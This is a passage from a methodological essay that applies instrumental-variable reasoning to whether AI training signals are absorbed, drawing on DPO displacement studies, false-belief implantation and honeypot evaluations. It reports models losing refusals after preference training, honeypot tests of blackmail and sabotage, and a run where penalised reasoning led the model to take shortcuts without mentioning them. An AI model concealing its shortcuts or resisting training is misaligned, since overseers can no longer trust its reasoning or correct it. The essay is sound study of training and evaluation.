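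The 60 runs that absorbed under the informative reward therefore consist of 10 always-takers and 50 compliers. The always-takers account for 1 of the 6 failures, which leaves 5 among the compliers, a failure rate of 10%. The 90 runs that did not absorb under placebo training consist of 40 never-takers and 50 compliers. Under the exclusion restriction, never-takers fail as often with placebo training as with the informative reward, so they account for 24 of the 49 failures. The other 25 are among the compliers, so absorption lowers the compliers' failure rate from 50% to 10%.

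| Type | Share of runs | Failure rate without absorption | Failure rate with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Always-taker | 10% | Unknown | 10% |
| Never-taker | 40% | 60% | Unknown |

The confounding is in the column for runs without absorption, where never-takers fail 60% of the time and compliers 50%, perhaps because the never-takers are less capable in some way that nobody recorded. As in the vitamin A trial, the as-treated and per-protocol comparisons therefore exaggerate the benefit, here by 6 and 4 points. More runs would not reveal the two unknown rates, because always-takers always acquire the behaviour and never-takers never do.

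## How incomplete is absorption, and do some models move the wrong way?

In the invented trial of 200 runs, the informative reward raised the share of runs that absorbed the signal by 50 percentage points, and no run absorbed less because of it. Neither may hold in real training. Nobody has measured either one on randomly assigned runs, so the closest evidence comes from studies that tracked individual preference pairs, or a few models' refusals, through preference training.

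### How many wrong rankings does DPO correct?

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO changes a model's rankings of the pairs it trains on. They counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model gave the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on human judgements of chatbot answers, with three seeds each, and sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly before and after training. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the held-out loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop training. The training loss fell throughout, mostly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

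These models are small and old, so the 10% is history and not an estimate for current systems. The explanation for it lies in the DPO objective, though, and doesn't depend on the size of the model. For a single pair, the DPO loss can be written as

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(a^{-}\mid x)}+c\right]\right),\qquad c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{+}\mid x)} .$$

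The constant $c$ is positive when the reference model favours the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the first logarithm is zero or more, or equivalently when $L\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the two terms in the bracket cancel and every pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. The table shows how far the loss must fall from there. Its last column assumes $\beta=0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used for Llama 2.

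| $\beta c$ | Loss needed for a correct ranking | How many times likelier the reference model makes the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.598 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 22,000 |

A factor of 22,000 is not extreme for whole responses, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. A difference of about 10% per fragment produces that factor over 100 fragments. Training can therefore reduce the average loss a good deal while most of the wrong rankings stay wrong.

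How incomplete this makes absorption depends on what counts as absorption. Except in pairs whose ranking went from right to wrong, the gap between the two responses kept moving in the intended direction. The first stage would therefore be large if any such movement counted as absorption, but small if a correct ranking were required. Ranking accuracy is also not a good measure of what a model will write. Chen and colleagues found that it rose early in training along with the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers, but later that rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

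Some of the shortfall may also come from the signal. Reward models assume that each response has a single score. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training then learns the closest preferences that scores can express. If a policy doesn't learn one of the lost preferences, that isn't incomplete absorption, because the reward never contained it.

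The four groups of pairs look very much like the compliance types.

| Ranking before DPO | Ranking after DPO | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Complier |
| Right | Right | Always-taker |
| Wrong | Wrong | Never-taker |
| Right | Wrong | Defier |

But compliance types are defined by comparing training on the informative signal with placebo training, and Chen and colleagues compared a trained model with an untrained one. Any training shifts some rankings, so a pair that went from right to wrong might have done so under placebo training too. The pairs also shared one model, so training on one pair could correct another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of other responses with a similar meaning. The table therefore describes changes within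 one run, not the compliance types of many runs.

### When training weakens the behaviour it rewards

Because DPO only widens the gap between two responses, both can become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves, and examines where the lost probability goes. It may go to responses that are just as good, which is harmless, or to responses that mean the opposite.

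Their simplest experiments used a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most. This happens because a language model represents each word as a vector, and a DPO step pushes the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected words. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes the large part they share, and the remainder can point towards words unrelated to "No".

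For longer responses Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score,

$$\langle h^{+},h^{-}\rangle-\lVert h^{+}\rVert^{2},$$

where $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and the rejected response. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and in the sets with the lowest scores the preferred responses gained.

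In the most serious result, training models to prefer refusals made them refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT, trained the same way on its own responses, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and DPO trained the model against one refusal in favour of another that closely resembled it. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, raised refusal rates instead. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses also raised them, but by less.

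A run that stops refusing unsafe requests after being trained to refuse them is a defier only if placebo training would have left its refusals intact. When both responses in a pair were of the same type, Razin and colleagues let a separate reward model choose the preferred one, and they report that choosing at random gave similar results. The drop in refusals therefore came more from the similarity of the responses than from the information in those labels. Placebo training that shuffled the labels on the same pairs might reduce refusals just as much, and the run would then be a never-taker, since it would lose the behaviour under either assignment.

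A signal that moves every run the wrong way is also easy to notice, because the first stage comes out negative. The harder case is a mixture. When each model writes its own training pairs, a checkpoint that already refuses most requests will produce many pairs of two refusals, while a checkpoint that refuses fewer will produce more pairs with a clear contrast. The same procedure could then weaken refusals in the first checkpoint and strengthen them in the second, and an average over many checkpoints would hide the difference. (A model that recognised its training might also resist it deliberately, but displacement requires nothing of the kind.)

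### What later work has repaired

Displacement occurs in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as well as in DPO. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes a milder form of displacement, in which correct answers gain hardly any probability or lose some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call search tools, and again finds that the effect is stronger when incorrect responses resemble correct ones. The penalty on incorrect responses seems to cause the effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares single training steps with and without the incorrect responses, and finds that correct responses gain less probability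 when the incorrect ones are included. Weakening the penalty on selected parts of the incorrect responses reduced the problem.

Several changes to the DPO objective now reduce or reverse displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) weakens the push against a rejected response once that response becomes very unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi compared this method with DPO and some of its published variants on Pythia-410M. The figures are changes in natural log-probability, so −11.9 means the preferred response became about 150,000 times less likely.

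| Method | Change for the preferred response | Change in the gap between the responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | +14.5 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | +14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | +7.8 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 to +1.3 | +8.5 to +8.9 |

Measuring absorption by the gap would rank DPO and DPO-Shift as the most successful methods, even though both made the preferred response far less likely.

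Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model with one that acts more strongly on a response whose probability has dropped. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under ordinary DPO, compared with 4.21% under their method, SquaredPO. A GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass but only 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO stayed near 51%. Preferred responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO.

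Keeping the preferred response's probability from falling does not determine how the probabilities of other responses change. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes an experiment in which DPO raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended, but also raised the probability of a third response that nobody preferred and that already had a high probability under the model. The repairs are progress on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, but they have mostly been judged by probabilities and answer quality. It is therefore still unclear how often a whole training run leaves a model with a weaker disposition than placebo training would have.

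### What a few defiers do to the estimate

Monotonicity removed defiers from the two equations behind the instrumental-variable ratio. Keeping them in gives

$$\frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{first stage}}=\frac{p_c\,\tau_c-p_d\,\tau_d}{p_c-p_d}=\tau_c+\frac{p_d}{p_c-p_d}\,(\tau_c-\tau_d).$$

The last term is the bias. It is zero if absorption has the same average effect on compliers and defiers. Otherwise, it grows as the share of defiers rises or the first stage shrinks.

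Suppose that in the invented trial 55% of runs are compliers, in which absorption lowers the audit failure rate by 35 points, and 5% are defiers, in which it raises the rate by 15. The intention-to-treat effect is $0.55\times(-35)-0.05\times15=-20$ points and the first stage is $0.55-0.05=0.50$, so the ratio is again −40 points. It now overstates the benefit to compliers by 5 points, and it isn't the average effect for defiers or for the two groups combined.

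More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because 200 runs drawn from the following population would, on average, give the same counts as the earlier table.

| Type | Share of runs | Failure rate without absorption | Failure rate with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 55% | 45.5% | 10.5% |
| Defier | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Always-taker | 5% | Unknown | 5% |
| Never-taker | 35% | 68.6% | Unknown |

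The data limit how many runs can be defiers. Defiers absorb under placebo training and fail to absorb under the informative reward. *Tolerating defiance?* (de Chaisemartin, 2017) points out that their share therefore cannot exceed the smaller of the percentages of runs that do each. In the invented trial, 10% of runs absorb under placebo training and 40% fail to absorb under the informative reward, so at most 10% are defiers. Across all populations that fit the table, the effect on compliers ranges from −32 to −49 points, so it is negative, though its size is uncertain.

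A small first stage removes that comfort. With 15% compliers, 10% defiers and the same two effects, the ratio would be −135 points, an impossible change in a failure rate. If training corrects as little as the DPO experiments suggest and also pushes some runs backwards, the trial would be in this territory. (A small first stage causes statistical trouble even without defiers.)

### Assumptions weaker than monotonicity

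De Chaisemartin proves that the ratio can still be interpreted when defiers exist, if some subgroup of the compliers is as large as the group of defiers and has the same average effect. That subgroup and the defiers cancel out, so the ratio is the average effect on the remaining compliers, whose share of the population equals the first stage. In the example, the condition holds if absorption harms about a tenth of the compliers (5% of all runs) by 15 points on average. The average effect on the other compliers (50% of all runs) is then −40.

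This condition is hard to judge directly, so de Chaisemartin gives simpler ones that imply it. When the outcome is pass or fail, it is enough that the effect of absorption on defiers has the same sign as the ratio. He applies this to a study of disability insurance and employment that uses as its instrument the leniency of the examiner who happens to handle each application. There may well be defiers, as with the two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. But standard economic models imply that receiving the insurance never makes a person more likely to work, so the effect on defiers should have the same sign as the estimate. A developer could argue similarly that a disposition to admit mistakes would not plausibly make any model conceal more failed tests, but that argument would have to rule out the example above, in which defiers get worse.

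A large first stage also helps here. De Chaisemartin simulated 4,000 populations consistent with each of two sets of trial results. His condition held in 67% of the populations when the first stage was 30 points and in 43% when it was 10 points.

Stochastic monotonicity, which Small and Tan proposed in 2007, requires that compliers outnumber defiers among units with the same potential outcomes. The ratio then has the right sign, but it can give some units a weight greater than one, so it is not the average effect in any definable group. *It's never too LATE* (Dahl, Huber and Mellace, 2017) instead allows both compliers and defiers, as long as the two groups don't share the same values of the outcome under a given treatment. An analyst can then estimate the effect for each group separately. The paper applies this method to the effect of schooling on men's pay, with quarter of birth as the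 instrument, and finds both compliers and defiers, with similar returns to education. The method needs an outcome with many values, such as an audit score, because the two groups can hardly avoid sharing values when the only outcomes are pass and fail.

All of these conditions concern pairs of potential values that an ordinary trial never shows together. In *Counting Defiers*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) ask how much a trial can still reveal about them. In their example, a doctor offers three of six smokers a payment to quit. Two of the three with the offer quit, and so does one of the three without it. There are 20 ways to pick the three who get the offer. If the six include no defiers (people whom the payment discourages from quitting), 8 of the 20 would produce these results. With one defier 6 would, and with two defiers 12 would. Of these three possibilities, the results are therefore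 most likely with two defiers. Christy and Kowalski call such evidence weak, and it would be a poor basis for declaring that a training method has no defiers.

### Counting defiers with branched runs

Branched runs avoid the guesswork, because they show both potential absorptions of each checkpoint. If 100 independently trained checkpoints matched the population above, the experimenter would find about 55 compliers and 5 defiers. Comparing the two branches of each complier would give the correct −35 points, and the same comparison among the defiers would give their +15. Neither calculation needs monotonicity. (The never-takers become useful too, since a difference between their branches would count against exclusion.)

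The precision still depends on the number of compliers. If only 10 of the 100 checkpoints comply, the effect is estimated from 10 pairs. Finding no defiers among the 100 checkpoints would not prove that there are none, since their true share could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

The more serious limit is that the two branches must share the random events of training as well as their checkpoint. In the model used for de Chaisemartin's simulations, a unit takes the treatment under assignment $z$ if its inclination $V_z$ reaches a threshold $v_z$. Vytlacil had earlier proved that having no defiers is equivalent to having $V_0=V_1$. For a training run, the inclination combines lasting features of the checkpoint with random events, such as the order of the data and the responses that the policy happens to sample. If those events differ between branches, so do $V_0$ and $V_1$.

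Chance alone can therefore create apparent defiers. Suppose that all checkpoints are alike, that 60% of branches absorb under the informative reward and 10% under placebo training, and that the branches' outcomes are independent. Then $0.10\times0.40=4\%$ of checkpoints will absorb only in the placebo branch. Finding 4 or 5 apparent defiers among 100 checkpoints would not be evidence that those checkpoints differ from the rest.

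The other consequence is that confounding returns. Suppose absorption has no effect on the audit. Half of all branches get lucky in training and fail the audit 20% of the time, while the unlucky half fail 60% of the time. Only the lucky branches absorb the informative reward, and no branch absorbs under placebo training.

| Luck of the two branches | Failure rate of apparent compliers, informative branch | Failure rate of apparent compliers, placebo branch | Apparent effect |
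|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Independent | 20% | 40% | −20 points |

If luck is independent between the informative and placebo branches, selecting the compliers means choosing checkpoints whose informative branch was lucky, while their placebo branches are an ordinary mix of lucky and unlucky. Comparing these branches repeats the error of comparing patients who adhere to treatment with patients who don't, even though the design seemed to have removed that error.

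The instrumental-variable ratio avoids this error. Over all checkpoints, both sets of branches fail 40% of the time, so the intention-to-treat effect and the ratio are both zero. Defiers that arise purely by chance need not bias the ratio either. If chance doesn't change the size of absorption's effect, compliers and defiers have the same average effect and the bias term is zero.

How closely an experimenter can match the randomness in two branches depends on the training method. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so both branches can process the same pairs in the same order and differ only in their labels. In reinforcement learning, a shared seed cannot keep the randomness matched once the branches diverge. The experimenter can check directly how much this randomness matters by training two branches of each checkpoint under the same assignment with different seeds. If the two often differ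 in absorption, a single pair of branches does not establish a checkpoint's type. The experimenter can then train several copies under each assignment and compare their averages, or return to the ratio and its assumptions.

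## Can absorption be measured apart from the behaviour it should cause?

Training runs have no equivalent of the pill counts used to check whether patients in a drug trial took their medicine. Experimenters therefore usually judge absorption from the model's behaviour, which is also the kind of thing they want to explain.

If the same test measures both absorption and the outcome, the instrumental-variable ratio is uninformative. Suppose a run counts as having absorbed the signal whenever it passes the audit. A reward that lowers the failure rate by 20 points then raises the share of runs that absorb the signal by 20 points, so the ratio is −20 ÷ 0.20 = −100 points. A reward that lowers the failure rate by only 3 points gives −3 ÷ 0.03, which is also −100 points.

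The invented trial of 200 runs avoided this by measuring absorption in conversations and the outcome in software work. An experimenter could also measure absorption in several other ways.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Score on the prompts used in training | Whether the model memorised the prompts or exploited errors in the reward model |
| Held-out reward | Score on new prompts | Whether the model exploited errors that also occur on new prompts |
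| Ranking accuracy | Whether the preferred response is likelier than the rejected one | What the model writes when left to itself |
| Internal direction | How far the model's activations have moved in a direction linked to a trait | Whether the movement is specific to the trait and affects behaviour |
| Challenge and transfer tests | Whether the model applies what it learned elsewhere and keeps to it under pressure | Behaviour in settings that nobody tested |

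Training reward is the easiest measure of absorption to collect, because training already computes it. But the placebo runs receive uninformative scores, so the experimenter has to score both groups afterwards with the informative reward model. A high score still doesn't show what the model learned. If a reward model favours both admitting a mistake and sounding apologetic, a run that learned only to sound apologetic can score as well as one that learned to admit mistakes. Testing on new prompts would expose a run that had memorised its training answers, but the apologetic run would still score well. A second reward model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Ranking accuracy needs no reward model, but in the DPO experiments it kept rising after the quality of the model's answers had begun to fall.

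### Movement inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by comparing the activations when the model flatters a user with those when it does not. They can then measure how far fine-tuning shifts the activations along that direction.

*Persona Vectors* (2025) applied this approach to traits such as sycophancy and found a strong correlation across fine-tuned models between the movement along a trait's direction and how much of the trait the model later displayed. That makes the movement a promising marker of absorption. As evidence about the effects of absorption, however, it is an as-treated comparison, because it sorts models by where they ended up. The models had trained on different data, which could have changed both the activations and the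 behaviour. (Researchers can also push a model along the direction deliberately, which is a different kind of experiment.)

Some of the change in a model's activations during fine-tuning is unrelated to the trait being trained. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes fine-tuning 24 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on a different trait, and measuring the average shift in activations over 50 neutral prompts. A single direction common to all the copies made up about half of each shift. Even with that direction removed, traits that were opposites in behaviour did not appear as opposites in the activations. Of the six groups of traits found in behaviour, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

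Placebo training should help, since placebo runs are also fine-tuned and should show much of the same general drift. Subtracting their average shift would remove the drift that both groups share. But an experimenter who recorded only the total distance moved in each run could mistake the drift for absorption.

Measured absorption also depends on the choice of prompts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on versions of Taboo, a game about a secret word, shifted their activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts. A trial that used neutral prompts could therefore record little absorption in a model that had changed a great deal in the situations it trained on. The experimenter should use the same prompts in every run and choose them before seeing any results.

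### Tests of whether a belief goes deep

The most thorough attempt to separate real uptake from imitation concerns facts rather than rewarded behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and asked how deeply the model believed them. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a rival tour, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

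They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, which they chose as the most convincing of 20. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters the parameters associated with a particular fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true.

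Their tests covered three aspects of belief. For *generality*, they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, for example, should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. For *robustness*, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. For *internal representation*, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones.

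| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Keeps to the fact under challenge | Often gives way | Often gives way | Usually, except for blatantly false facts |
| Ordinary probe classifies the fact as true | Usually | Less often | Usually, except for the most blatantly false facts |
| Stricter probe cannot tell it from true facts | No | No | Only for the most plausible facts |

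One test of absorption is not enough. Models given the system prompt used the false fact in related tasks, and an ordinary probe classified it as true, but many abandoned it when challenged. A trial that measured absorption only by transfer, or only by the ordinary probe, would have counted these models as having absorbed the fact.

A model can also pass one test and fail another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found that letting a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model think for up to 1,200 tokens (fragments of text) before it answered made almost no difference to its implanted beliefs.

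The stricter probe's results are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction that separated the false ones from genuine knowledge. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of this wording, so detection does not prove that the model disbelieved a fact.

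Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in tags, then tested the model on new facts. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such responses was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

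The belief was shallower than these rates suggest. When a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the false fact, it abandoned the belief more often than models fine-tuned on documents about that one fact. An internal measure suggested a firmer belief. It counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" surfaced while the model answered, using a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The count for a false fact in the tags was about as low as for true facts.

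Challenge and transfer tests could be adapted to a rewarded disposition. In the invented trial, testers could tell a model that its users prefer not to hear about errors, and see whether it still admits them. But there is no agreed equivalent of a true statement on which to train a probe for a disposition. Slocum and colleagues also caution that their work covers isolated facts, not values. Transfer tests also resemble the audit more closely as they become more varied and realistic. If testers plant errors in software work, for example, they are already measuring most of the outcome.

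### When training changes the test

Training can also stop a test from measuring the disposition. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in "honeypots", fictional scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation, which lowered the rate to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its ethics lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

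Training on scenarios like the honeypot tests improved honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, and the model trained on these also did better on a broader audit. The two models had therefore learned different things, even though their honeypot scores were nearly the same.

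If a trial measured absorption by the honeypot score and used the audit as its outcome, training on scenarios like the honeypot's would produce a large first stage and almost no change in the outcome, so the ratio would be close to zero. An analyst would conclude that the disposition has no effect on the audit, when the models might never have acquired it.

Whether a model knows a rule is also an imperfect measure of whether it follows the rule. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the models' answers to open-ended questions about their values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026)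 found that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of intended behaviour.

In other cases the reward affects the evidence used to measure absorption. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

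A measure of absorption based on the written reasoning would have counted that run as a success. Sutradhar and Roger had a similar problem when they added reinforcement learning that rewarded their model for acting on a fact and never mentioning the tags. The measured belief rate rose on several tests, but they warn that the model may simply have learned not to mention its source.

Such errors do not cancel between the two groups, because only one group receives the reward that causes them. Suppose an informative reward lowers the audit failure rate by 10 points and leads 20% of runs to acquire the disposition, but leads 50% to pass the test for it. The ratio is then −10 ÷ 0.50 = −20 points, but the effect on the runs that acquired the disposition is −10 ÷ 0.20 = −50 points. A measure that the reward puts no direct pressure on is therefore more trustworthy, even if it is cruder.

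### Why a yes-or-no threshold breaks exclusion

Most of these measures vary by degree. For example, a model may admit 20% of its errors after placebo training and 70% after informative training. The invented trial reduced this scale to a yes or no, based on whether the model in each run admitted most of its errors. This is convenient but can greatly distort the estimate.

The ratio doesn't need a yes-or-no treatment. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, extended it to treatments with several levels, such as years of schooling. Let $D$ run from level 0 to level $J$, and let $Y(j)$ be the outcome at level $j$. If assignment never lowers anyone's level and affects the outcome only through that level, then

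$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\omega_j\,E\big[Y(j)-Y(j-1)\mid D(1)\ge j>D(0)\big],$$

$$\omega_j=\frac{P\big(D(1)\ge j>D(0)\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{J}P\big(D(1)\ge i>D(0)\big)} .$$

The ratio is a weighted average of the effects of moving up one level, with each level weighted in proportion to the share of units that assignment moves past it. In one example, American men born early in the year started school at an older age, so they could reach the legal leaving age with slightly less education. In the 1980 census, men born in the last quarter of the year had 0.151 more years of schooling than men born in the first quarter, and their weekly wages were about 1.35% higher. Dividing the wage difference by the schooling difference gives a return of about 8.9% per year of schooling.

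Cutting the scale at a threshold leaves the numerator of the IV estimate unchanged, but the denominator now counts only the units that cross. Units that move up without crossing are counted as never-takers or always-takers, and if their outcomes change, the exclusion restriction fails. Marshall (2016) shows in *Coarsening Bias* that this can inflate estimates substantially, by an amount that depends on the first stage and on how the outcome responds at different levels.

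Suppose absorption is the share of planted errors that a model admits, the informative reward raises this share by 0.5 in every run, and each increase of 0.1 lowers the audit failure rate by 4 points.

| Share of runs | Absorption, placebo | Absorption, informative | Crosses 0.8? | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes | −20 points |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.7 | No | −20 points |

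The intention-to-treat effect is −20 points. With the full scale, the ratio is −20 ÷ 0.5 = −40 points for a move from no absorption to complete absorption, which is correct. With a threshold of 0.8, only 20% of runs cross, and the ratio is −20 ÷ 0.2 = −100 points. That could be true only if every one of those runs would have failed the audit without absorption and none failed with it. Their failure rate actually fell by 20 points. The other 80% of runs produced 16 of the 20 points in the intention-to-treat effect, and those 16 points are wrongly attributed to the runs that crossed.

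The answer also depends on where the experimenter puts the threshold.

| Threshold | Runs that cross | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | −25 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | −20 points |
| 0.8 | 20% | −100 points |

A threshold does no harm if changes in absorption that don't cross it have no effect on the outcome, as when a disposition is either present or absent. Otherwise, using the full scale is safer.

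The full scale is also less affected by random measurement error. If the errors average zero in both groups, they don't change the difference between the group averages, but errors in a yes-or-no measure usually do. Suppose the test in the original invented trial, where absorption really was yes or no, had detected 80% of the runs that absorbed the signal and wrongly passed 20% of the others. The first stage would have shrunk from 0.50 to 0.30, and the estimate would have changed from −40 to −67 points.

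The scale still needs a meaningful unit. The share of errors admitted has one, but a distance in activation space or a reward score does not, so "−40 points per unit" would be hard to interpret with either of those measures. No run moved from 0 to 1, so −40 is the effect of that move only if the effect per unit is the same all along the scale, including at levels that no run passed through.

### When to take the measurement

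Absorption can change considerably within a run. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. Features that went with higher reward at the start generally became stronger and those that went with lower reward became weaker, until both levelled off after about three to five training steps. The size and path of the change differed between features. The researchers had frozen the scores attached to each response, so the changes reflected which responses the model wrote. They predicted the changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its association with reproductive success. Across three seeds, the predictions correlated with the observed changes at 0.98.

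Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Methods like these could record absorption throughout a run instead of only at the end.

Traits can also change when the training data contain no signal about them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models' preferences for particular animals during fine-tuning on data generated without any such preference. Some preferences rose, others fell, and some spiked briefly before returning towards their starting point. Preferences that were stronger at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A change since the start of training is therefore weak evidence of absorption, and the trait has to be compared with its level in placebo runs at the same step.

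The training step at which absorption is measured can change the estimate even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose 60% of informative runs and 10% of placebo runs show the behaviour halfway through training, and by the end the placebo share has risen to 35% while the informative share is unchanged. If the audit at the end finds a difference of −20 points, the ratio is −40 points with the earlier measurement and −80 with the later one. The earlier measurement misses runs that absorbed late. The later one groups runs that have just acquired the behaviour with runs that have had it for most of training, and the two may do differently on the audit. Murray and Hernán's objection to using an instrument for a daily drug applies here, because a single yes or no cannot describe a treatment that starts and stops.

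An experimenter can reduce the problem by fixing the measurement time in advance and choosing an outcome that depends only on the finished model's disposition. If the history of absorption also matters, for instance because the model briefly acquired a habit and learned something else from it, then assignment affects the outcome in a way that the final measurement of absorption doesn't capture.

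## Does the training signal act only through being absorbed?

The instrumental-variable ratio attributes the whole difference between the assigned groups to absorption. It can't measure how much of a training signal's effect comes through other routes, because the exclusion restriction assumes those routes have no effect. For example, if a reward for admitting mistakes also made a model a better programmer, the model would have fewer failed tests to conceal. It would pass more audits even if it hadn't learned to admit mistakes, and the ratio would count that improvement as a benefit of absorption.

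We can't detect this from the counts in the invented trial of 200 runs, where the informative reward lowered the audit failure rate by 20 points and the ratio was −40 points. At least three very different populations would produce the same counts. In the table, a direct effect is any effect of assignment on the outcome that doesn't pass through absorption. Each arrow runs from the failure rate under placebo training to the rate under the informative reward.

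| Direct effect | Effect of absorption on compliers | Never-takers | Compliers | Always-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −40 points | 60% → 60% | 50% → 10% | 10% → 10% |
| −5 points on every run | −30 points | 65% → 60% | 46% → 11% | 10% → 5% |
| −22 points on never-takers and compliers | 0 | 82% → 60% | 32% → 10% | 10% → 10% |

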